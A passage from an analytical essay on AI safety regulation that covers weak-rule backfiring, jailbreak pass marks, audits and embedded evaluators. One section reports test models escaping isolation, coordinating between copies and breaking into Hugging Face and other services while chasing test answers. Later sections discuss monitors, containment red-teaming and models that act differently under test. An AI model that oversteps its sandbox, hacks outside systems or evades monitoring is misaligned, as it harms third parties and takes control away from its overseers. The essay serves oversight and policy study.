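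Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, also worries that a fine can lead companies to treat a duty as something they can pay to ignore. He cites a study of day-care centres that began fining parents who collected their children late. Lateness increased, apparently because parents stopped feeling guilty and treated the fine as a charge for extra time. The study is weak evidence about companies, which already think in terms of costs. Zeltser doubts that most companies care about their social obligations, and if he is right, most have little sense of duty for a fine to weaken.

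A fine can work as a price even without that psychological effect. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on computing, and monitoring would add 20% to that cost. Skipping it saves $200 million, so a single $1 million penalty would hardly matter. The power to stop a release would matter much more.

Zeltser does not want to abolish security rules, and accepts that they exist because organisations failed to protect data on their own. But a rule can improve the worst companies while making the best ones complacent. Complacency is likely to be greatest when officials check something narrow. For example, training a classifier to get Claude Fable 5 back online left Anthropic less time to address techniques that officials had not seen.

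### A model in which weak rules reduce safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to show how a minimum could make products less safe. Their model has a general developer, which builds an AI model, and a specialist, which adapts it for a field such as health care. Events happen in this order:

1. A regulator announces a minimum safety level for the general developer, the specialist or both.
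2. The general developer decides how much to invest in performance and safety, or stays out of the market.
3. The specialist sees the result and decides how much to add to each, or stays out.
4. The companies share the revenue, which rises with the product's final performance and safety.

In the paper's simplest example, they split the revenue equally. Their profits are

$$\text{general developer: } \tfrac{1}{2}(p_1+s_1)-p_0^2-s_0^2$$

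$$\text{specialist: } \tfrac{1}{2}(p_1+s_1)-(p_1-p_0)^2-(s_1-s_0)^2.$$

Here *p*₀ and *s*₀ are the levels of performance and safety that the general developer reaches, and *p*₁ and *s*₁ are the final levels. The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the last. Solving the example under four sets of rules gives these results:

| Minimum for general developer | Minimum for final product | General developer's safety level | Final safety level | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
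|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| None | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.388 | 0.228 |
| None | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.488 | 0.128 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.438 | 0.438 |

Without rules, each company contributes 0.25 to safety. With a minimum of 0.4 for the final product, the general developer contributes nothing, because it knows the specialist has to reach 0.4 anyway. The specialist does just enough to comply, and final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The general developer loses 0.05 in revenue because the product is less safe, but saves 0.0625 in costs.

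In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 for the specialist alone reduces safety. More generally, a minimum can reduce safety only when it is no higher than the level the companies would have reached anyway. It must also cover the specialist, whether or not the general developer has a separate minimum. Suitable minimums for both can make the product safer and both companies richer, as in the last row, because each can invest without fear that the other will take advantage.

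This is a useful warning about who should bear a duty. The EU's Article 15 applies to providers of high-risk systems, many of which build on somebody else's model. If regulators accepted a lower standard than those providers already do, the developers of the underlying models might cut back on safety. Article 55 reduces that risk by placing duties on the developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53 covers only large developers, so this effect should not arise there.

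Laufer and colleagues' model does not include an attacker. It combines misuse, malfunctions and other harms into a single safety number, and it assumes the regulator can tell exactly whether a company has met the minimum. It therefore cannot show whether a compliant product would withstand a jailbreak. It does suggest that the developer of a general-purpose AI model might leave jailbreak protection to the companies that use it. That could be worse than Laufer and colleagues' model implies, since an attacker could choose whichever company's product had the weakest protection.

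### How OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

The largest recent changes to OpenAI's internal controls followed an incident rather than a new rule. In July 2026 the company was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

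No human directed the attack. The models were looking for solutions to their test, which had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Copies of the models that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed during the incident were among those 198. Most copies already had the right answer but believed the grading program would also check how they had found it. The program did not check this, so breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

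Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

Nobody at OpenAI wanted this to happen, but the models behaved much more like attackers than like equipment failing by accident. They searched for weaknesses, shared what worked and tried again after OpenAI rebuilt one of the systems they had exploited.

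Some of the remedies, though, would be useless against a human attacker because they involve changing the model or its tasks. OpenAI can train its models to stop when a task seems impossible and to distrust instructions from other models. It can also remove broken tasks that encourage cheating. The incident therefore belongs in a third category, model misbehaviour, which requires these changes as well as defences that can withstand an intelligent opponent.

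Several of OpenAI's existing safeguards were not running during the test. The company had turned off protections that its customers' models have, to measure what the models could do. It already monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise its systems during the same kind of test.

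OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The monitoring in place in July would probably have done worse, because OpenAI has since improved its monitor using what it learned from the incident. And an alert helps only if someone acts on it. In late May, an internal team noticed models sending messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not understand its significance. Target's staff also received warnings before thieves took customers' data.

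This incident supports the argument for minimum requirements. OpenAI could have caught the models sooner with monitoring it already had, and a rule requiring that monitoring in all such tests would have made an omission less likely. OpenAI has now adopted such a rule, which requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour.

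### The layers that laboratories build

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes containment during research, monitoring during internal use, and safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour after release.

OpenAI has built offline environments for research and strengthened the barriers between tasks. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes using the company's strongest models to attack these barriers. The models found ways to escape from isolated virtual computers, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been separate. This was a much more demanding test than checking that the barriers were switched on, but it could still miss methods that only a future model would find.

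When its monitoring raises a severe alert, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof, since staff are expected to pause the activity if they are still unsure. The company is working towards automatic shutdowns for severe problems.

After release, a model needs protection against many people the company does not know. The Frontier Model Forum lists detection and access controls among the industry's main measures. Detection includes classifiers like those on Fable 5. Access controls can include checking who holds an account or reserving a dangerous ability for vetted customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

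The next table shows the main threat each layer addresses and what led companies to build it. Companies do not always explain their motives, so the table marks conclusions drawn from timing or context as inferences.

| Layer | Main threat | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Offline research environments | Model misbehaviour | The July incident, for OpenAI's current version |
| Monitoring of tests and internal use | Model misbehaviour | Voluntary at first; OpenAI expanded it after the incident |
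| Blocking dangerous requests after release | Human attackers, and some model misbehaviour | Voluntary frameworks, which laws later reinforced (inference) |
| Account checks and restricted access | Human attackers (inference) | Mostly company policy, with some government pressure (inference) |

These layers can also limit accidents. For example, an isolated environment limits the damage from a program that deletes files by mistake. But none of the layers seems to be mainly for preventing ordinary accidents. Developers address those more directly by testing how models respond to typical users, including people in distress.

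Voluntary frameworks have strongly influenced these layers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists safeguards for released models in 12 companies' policies and protection against model theft in 11. Companies that share a commitment can still differ in how well they protect their models, as FAR.AI's tests show.

OpenAI keeps its legal and voluntary commitments partly separate. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that meet legal computing thresholds, while its Preparedness Framework can apply to other models and go beyond what the law requires. This is some evidence that OpenAI is not aiming only for the legal minimum. But its voluntary commitments are much easier to change than a law. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August.

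### What system cards and safety cases can show

Most of what the public knows about these layers comes from the developers. Their safety frameworks and system cards let an outsider check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but may reveal little about whether an attacker would succeed.

In its August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it measures safety at the lowest reasoning settings available to users, because these represent the vast majority of use. It measures capabilities at the highest setting to find the upper limit. Testing safety at the lowest settings makes sense for estimating how often an ordinary user will get a harmful answer, but the resulting score does not show how long an attacker who tries every setting would need to get one.

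OpenAI has separately recommended that evaluation reports specify what claim a test was designed to support. A developer could then give readers separate evidence for the claims "ordinary users rarely get dangerous answers" and "an expert could not get them in three weeks".

A safety case takes this further. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, also emphasise the setting in which a company will deploy the system. For instance, a case for use by trusted staff provides little evidence that public release is safe.

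Suppose a developer claims that a model will not help amateurs make a biological weapon. The developer might argue that the classifier blocks dangerous requests, that amateurs cannot get past it, and that monitoring will catch those who keep trying. Test results on plainly worded requests would support only the first step. The second would need tests in which people try to defeat the classifier, and the third would need evidence that staff respond to alerts quickly enough. Writing out the argument makes such gaps easier to find, though the developer could still underestimate the attacker.

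Independent review can expose a weak argument even when the evidence is presented honestly. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 and found that it generally represented the evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of another Anthropic report, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The review did not show that the risk was high, but a reader who saw only Anthropic's conclusion would have been more confident than the evidence justified.

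### What embedded assessors may see and publish

Reviewing a finished report or model can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the misbehaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Apollo has a stake in this work, but its point about timing is correct.

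Anthropic announced an independent evaluation arrangement with METR in October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish all its evidence because some would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets outsiders examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's team has company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require redactions, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) states that the company cannot veto METR's reports.

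OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had promised similar access in September. In November the company announced agreements that give Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire narrower roles. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. The table compares METR's access at Anthropic with the access granted under the two OpenAI agreements whose terms are clearest.

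| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A few models, selected safety tests and records of earlier runs |
| What it may publish | Results of its risk assessments | Two reports | A report on released models |
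| What the company may remove | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff involved and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI provides the computing power and equipment. Transluce can disclose which requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions.

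Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, such as the one that drove the Hugging Face break-in. If Transluce found a similar problem in another internal model, it could still report it to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI has commercial reasons for this restriction, but it covers some of the models that outsiders know least about.

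*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. This rule prevents rumours from being published as findings, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence that may be hard to obtain elsewhere.

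NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls well short of what Altman promised.

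Even much broader access can produce a report that outsiders cannot fully check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Readers learned more than they would have from Anthropic alone, but had to trust METR's judgment on the points that mattered most.

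That trust depends on METR's independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that METR had close social ties to AI companies and too few staff, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it had. METR has acknowledged the social ties, but its willingness to criticise Anthropic's risk report suggests that they have not silenced it. Unlike a government bank examiner, however, METR needs the company's permission to return.

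The first OpenAI assessments also focus on how models behave during training and internal use. They may reveal whether a model would evade monitoring, but they are not designed to show how easily a criminal could jailbreak it after release. Outsiders still have to rely on other tests, such as Gray Swan's, to assess that risk.

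## What the cases share, and how AI rules could separate the threats

The table below compares the earlier cases by what went wrong, who tested the control by attacking it, and what happened after a failed test.

| Case | Main way of failing | Who tested by attacking | What followed a failed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment cards | Assessors checked without attacking; some checks were careless and some controls lapsed | Testers whom the company hired | The company fixed the listed faults and tried again |
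| Airport checkpoints | Before 2001, the rules assumed attackers who wanted to live; later, screeners missed hidden weapons | Government red teams | Often no repair for years |
| Cockpit doors | The rule assumed that the danger was outside the cockpit | No red team on public record | After the Germanwings crash, a two-person recommendation that regulators later relaxed |
| Nuclear plants | The rule leaves some attackers, such as hijacked aircraft, to others; mock attacks expose weak defences at some plants | Teams that the industry manages, under NRC supervision | Temporary protection, then a lasting repair |
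| Banks | Basic controls, such as passwords and monitoring, were weak | Red teams that the bank hires | A repair plan that supervisors follow up, but no failing grade |
| LiteLLM | The standards did not require an attack; the certificates may also have been based on false evidence | Nobody, as far as the public knows | No failed test, but the company rebuilt its release system after the breach |
| Claude Fable 5 | No rule set a pass mark | Government, private and company testers, then Amazon | Almost three weeks offline and a new classifier |

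A rule meant to stop attackers can still fail if regulators expect the wrong kind of attacker. Regulators wrote the rules for checkpoints and cockpit doors to stop hijackers, but they expected a hijacker at the checkpoint to want to live and, later, a hijacker on the plane to be outside the cockpit.

With Fable 5, the problem was instead that nobody had decided beforehand what test result would count as a failure. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a paper from the advocacy group ARI, calls the June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". If they were, the scheme had no published standard for getting a licence.

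### Gaps in coverage and in repairs

Attackers often got in through something the check did not cover. Target's thieves used a refrigeration contractor's login, and LiteLLM's attackers used a security scanner. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this kind of mistake an abstraction error. An audit is right about the part it examined, but readers take the finding to cover the whole company. They describe four ways this could happen at an AI developer:

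- The auditor examines the main public model, but a version customised for one client has weaker controls.
- The company changes a filter or gives the model a new tool after the audit.
- Each component is safe on its own, but the combination is dangerous.
- The public service is secure, but the servers that store the model are not.

Finding a weakness did not guarantee that it would be fixed. Nuclear operators have a clear duty to act on what a mock attack reveals, but the TSA set no deadlines for its own offices to fix weaknesses.

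### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A group that attacks a nuclear plant will probably get one attempt, and failure could mean prison or death. Someone attacking an AI model can make thousands of attempts from home, and can practise on a downloaded model without any company noticing.

The ease of repeating attacks on AI models also helps testers. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models for its leaderboard, whereas the NRC completed 33 mock attacks in 2025. Repairs can be much faster too. Airliners without a second cockpit barrier may fly for decades, but *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that updates its model and filters every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks.

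But an AI product also changes much faster than a cockpit door, which is the same a year after its approval. An AI company may replace a model or adjust its filters within weeks, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days.

Attackers can also switch models in minutes. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a race over whether an attacker finds a weak model before giving up or attracting attention. A rule that covered only the most careful companies would mostly send attackers to other companies' models, so the rule should apply to every model with the same dangerous ability, whoever makes it.

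### A two-part rule for biological misuse

Suppose a regulator wants to cover models that could, without safeguards, help an amateur make a biological weapon. It could write one requirement for ordinary use and another for attacks. The numbers below are illustrative, although the attacker's budget and the two-week repair period come from published examples.

| | Reliability part | Attack part |
|---|---|---|
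| Threat | People who ask plainly, without trying to get past the safeguards | An amateur with $30,000, three months, several paid accounts and every published jailbreak |
| Tester | The developer, with spot checks by an auditor | Five outside experts whom the regulator assigns |
| Test | 3,000 dangerous requests and 2,000 harmless biology questions, drawn at random from larger sets | 150 hours of attacks by each expert, using a set of 100 dangerous requests |
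| Pass mark | No dangerous answers, and no more than 29 harmless questions refused | No expert gets useful answers to more than 10 requests |
| After a failure | Repair within 30 days | Temporary block within three days and a tested repair within two weeks |
| Expiry | One year | Six months, or sooner after a significant change |

The attack test and the test of how often the model refuses harmless questions must both use the same version of the model with the same settings. Otherwise a developer could use strict filters for the first test and lenient ones for the second.

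By the rule of three, if a model gives no dangerous answers in 3,000 requests, a regulator can be 95% confident that its miss rate is at most about 0.1%. But a model with a true miss rate of only 0.02% would still give at least one dangerous answer, and so fail the test, 45% of the time. Allowing up to two dangerous answers in 6,300 requests would give the regulator the same confidence and reduce that model's chance of failing to about 13%.

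The limit on refusals stops a developer from passing by blocking all biology questions. Refusing 29 or fewer of 2,000 harmless questions would show with 95% confidence that the true refusal rate is below 2%.

The attack part starts with a description of the attacker. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers say which attackers their safeguards are meant to stop. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Hardware evaluators already use more detailed descriptions. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, rates attacks by factors including time, expertise, equipment and knowledge of the product.

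The testers should be more skilled than the attacker they represent, because real attackers outnumber them and have more time. Three months of full-time work is about 520 hours, so a 150-hour test assumes that an expert works about three and a half times as fast as an amateur. The regulator would need evidence for that ratio. Even if all five experts failed, the 95% upper limit on the share of similar experts who could succeed would be 45%, so the test is much better evidence about amateurs than about experts.

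Measuring the effort needed to find a jailbreak is not enough, because others can copy the jailbreak once it is found. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) scores finding an attack and carrying it out separately, then adds the two scores. For AI, the total could hide a serious problem, because a jailbreak that took months to find might take seconds to reuse. The deadline for repairs limits how long a published jailbreak stays useful.

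Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) suggest the two-week deadline in *AI Security Priorities* as an example for urgent vulnerabilities, with four weeks for high-priority ones. They also want testers to check each repair. For a jailbreak, the check should include variations on the original technique. The rule would also need an open reporting channel like the one Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose.

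Deciding which changes should end a certificate early is harder, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on it. One solution would be to rerun a cheap automated test after every change and call back the red team only if the results get noticeably worse.

### From hours of work to a level of risk

A pass mark of 150 hours does not show how much danger remains. Clymer and colleagues propose a way to estimate this. Each member of a red team tries to get answers to a representative set of dangerous requests, and the developer records how many they obtain over time. Banning red-team members' accounts would interrupt the test, so the developer instead adds the time that a separate team needed to get round a ban.

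The developer then estimates how long amateurs would persist and how likely they would be to succeed after a given amount of work. Here is a simplified example with invented numbers, in which 100 people start a serious attempt each year:

| Situation | Chance of success for each of 90 people who stop after a month | Chance for each of 10 people who continue for six months | Expected successes a year |
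|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 0% | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| AI model without safeguards | 0.1% | 2% | 0.29 |
| AI model with safeguards that take two months to break | 0% | 1% | 0.10 |

The model adds 0.28 expected successes a year without safeguards and 0.09 with them, so the safeguards remove about two-thirds of the added risk. They do this mostly by using up the attackers' time. If somebody publishes a working jailbreak, the risk rises back towards the figure in the second row until the developer fixes the flaw.

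This method relies on uncertain inputs. Nobody has good data on how many people would keep trying for six months, and doubling that number in the last row would double the expected successes. Clymer and colleagues rely partly on surveys of experts. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* gives an example of an even stricter limit, which requires a system's yearly chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths to be below one in ten million. No practical test could confirm such a figure directly. A regulator could more easily enforce a pass mark in hours of effort, and ask the developer to explain separately why that much effort would keep the risk acceptable.

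### A third part for model misbehaviour

A rule on biological misuse would not have prevented OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face, because no user was asking for dangerous help. Making an attack more difficult or expensive also helps less here, because a model can keep trying past the point where a person might give up, for as long as its task and computing budget allow.

A third part would need to limit what models can reach during training, testing and internal use. It would also set deadlines for monitors to detect a breach and for staff to stop the model. Red teams could test this by having capable models attack the barriers, as OpenAI has done, and should repeat the test before the company gives a more capable model the same access.

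Gekker and colleagues recommend a separate threat model for AI systems that attack the computers they run on. Such systems may already have an employee's access to internal systems. They can coordinate with copies of themselves and make thousands of attempts in parallel, but they cannot plug in a USB device without human help. Gekker and colleagues also warn against relying on one AI agent to approve another's actions, because agents with similar training may make the same mistakes.

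Model misbehaviour could undermine the other two parts as well. Clymer and colleagues' argument depends on the model behaving the same way in tests as with real users. If it doesn't, a good result in either part may be worthless.

### Two proposals for auditing AI companies

Brundage and colleagues treat deliberate misuse and unintended model behaviour as separate risks, alongside information security and social harms such as addiction. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which show how much confidence an audit justifies. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

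| Level | Length | What auditors may still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Differences between the company's documents and its practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months | Problems in systems they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
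| 4: very high | Continuous | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend the first level for all frontier developers, and the second as a near-term goal for those with the most advanced models. In January they thought the third might be possible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if investment began soon. METR's work inside Anthropic looks closer to the second level than the first, because METR can see much more than the finished model.

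*AI Security Priorities* draws on the views of more than 20 experts, industry leaders and government leaders. They ranked specifications for top-level red teams second for cost-effectiveness, and methods for auditing AI companies seventh for importance. Gekker and colleagues want the specifications to match named classes of attacker, from persistent non-state groups to the best-resourced governments, and to state the red team's required size, available time and permitted tactics. Without these details, a company could hire a small team, forbid its most useful methods and still claim to have passed.

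One proposal's assurance levels describe how confident an auditor is, while the other's classes describe how strong an attacker the defences must withstand. An audit could establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards stop amateurs but not a foreign intelligence service. A certificate should therefore state both the level of assurance and the strength of attacker it covers.

Both papers call for independent auditors and ongoing checks, and both warn that audits could become box-ticking exercises. They differ more on who should carry out the test attacks. Gekker and colleagues think government red teams with access to intelligence can do better than commercial ones. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under a supervisory body like the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies. A combination seems best, with private teams testing safeguards against amateurs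 and governments testing protection against other governments.

*AI Security Priorities* was partly written by employees of Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming, and it discloses that Irregular could profit from its recommendations. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models. These interests are a good reason to test whether companies that score well in audits have fewer security incidents, as Gekker and colleagues themselves propose. The payment-card industry has never answered that question convincingly.

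An earlier proposal, *Certified Safe* (2024), is based on the approval process for new aircraft designs. The regulator would list requirements during a model's training, and the developer would run experiments to show that the model met them. *Certified Safe* describes two major challenges, which are writing a complete list and designing reliable experiments. Attackers make both harder because they look for whatever the list leaves out.

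### Objections to separate rules

The AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so a rule that allowed no jailbreaks would probably ban every advanced model. Lawmakers may still be reluctant to approve a safeguard they know somebody can break. Smartcard evaluators deal with a similar problem by grading how hard an attack is. The first pass mark for AI could reflect what the best-protected models already achieve. The illustrative 150 hours is almost four weeks of work, roughly in line with Gleave's estimate for those models. If even the best available protection were inadequate for a very dangerous model, which is possible, the regulator would have to refuse approval or restrict access.

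Publishing a description of the attacker that safeguards must be designed to stop could help real attackers, which is why the NRC keeps part of its own description secret. An AI regulator could publish the assumed attacker's skill, budget and time, but withhold the test requests and any successful techniques. A well-funded group would learn that the safeguards were not designed to stop it, but it could probably guess that already. The public would gain much more, because it could judge whether the standard was demanding enough.

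Good red teams are scarce, and Gekker and colleagues say no commercial service can fully imitate the best-resourced governments. This is a serious obstacle to certifying protection against foreign intelligence services, but it matters less for the biological example, which concerns amateurs. Cheap automated attacks could first screen out models with obvious weaknesses, leaving experts to test the rest. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers as auditors and giving legal protection to those who test in good faith.

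The cost would be hardest on small developers. At $200 an hour, the 750 hours of red-teaming in the example would cost $150,000. That is 0.03% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year, but 3% for one that makes $5 million. Exempting small companies would be risky because attackers could use their models instead. A better exemption would cover models that lack the dangerous ability. A company that builds on another developer's model could also reuse that developer's test results if it kept the safeguards unchanged.

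Fixing the length of tests in advance would make costs more predictable. A European standard for other technology products, *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), already fixes test length and sets the skills evaluators need. Governments could pay for some tests, but a small company with a dangerous model would still face a larger burden relative to its size than a large company would.

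Finally, the two parts can conflict, just as a stronger cockpit door kept out both hijackers and rescuers. A developer that tightens its filters to pass the attack test may start refusing too many harmless questions. If the tighter filters stopped every expert but raised the refusal rate from 1% to 4%, the developer would fail the reliability part. It would then need either a more accurate filter or a way to answer vetted biologists' questions.

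Emergency repairs create a similar conflict, because the developer may have no time to test their effect on ordinary users. The rule could allow a temporary block to exceed the refusal limit for two weeks, provided the developer reported it. One regulator should oversee both parts of the rule so that it can decide which risk matters more. A single requirement for "safe" AI would not remove these conflicts, and developers would probably settle them without telling the public.
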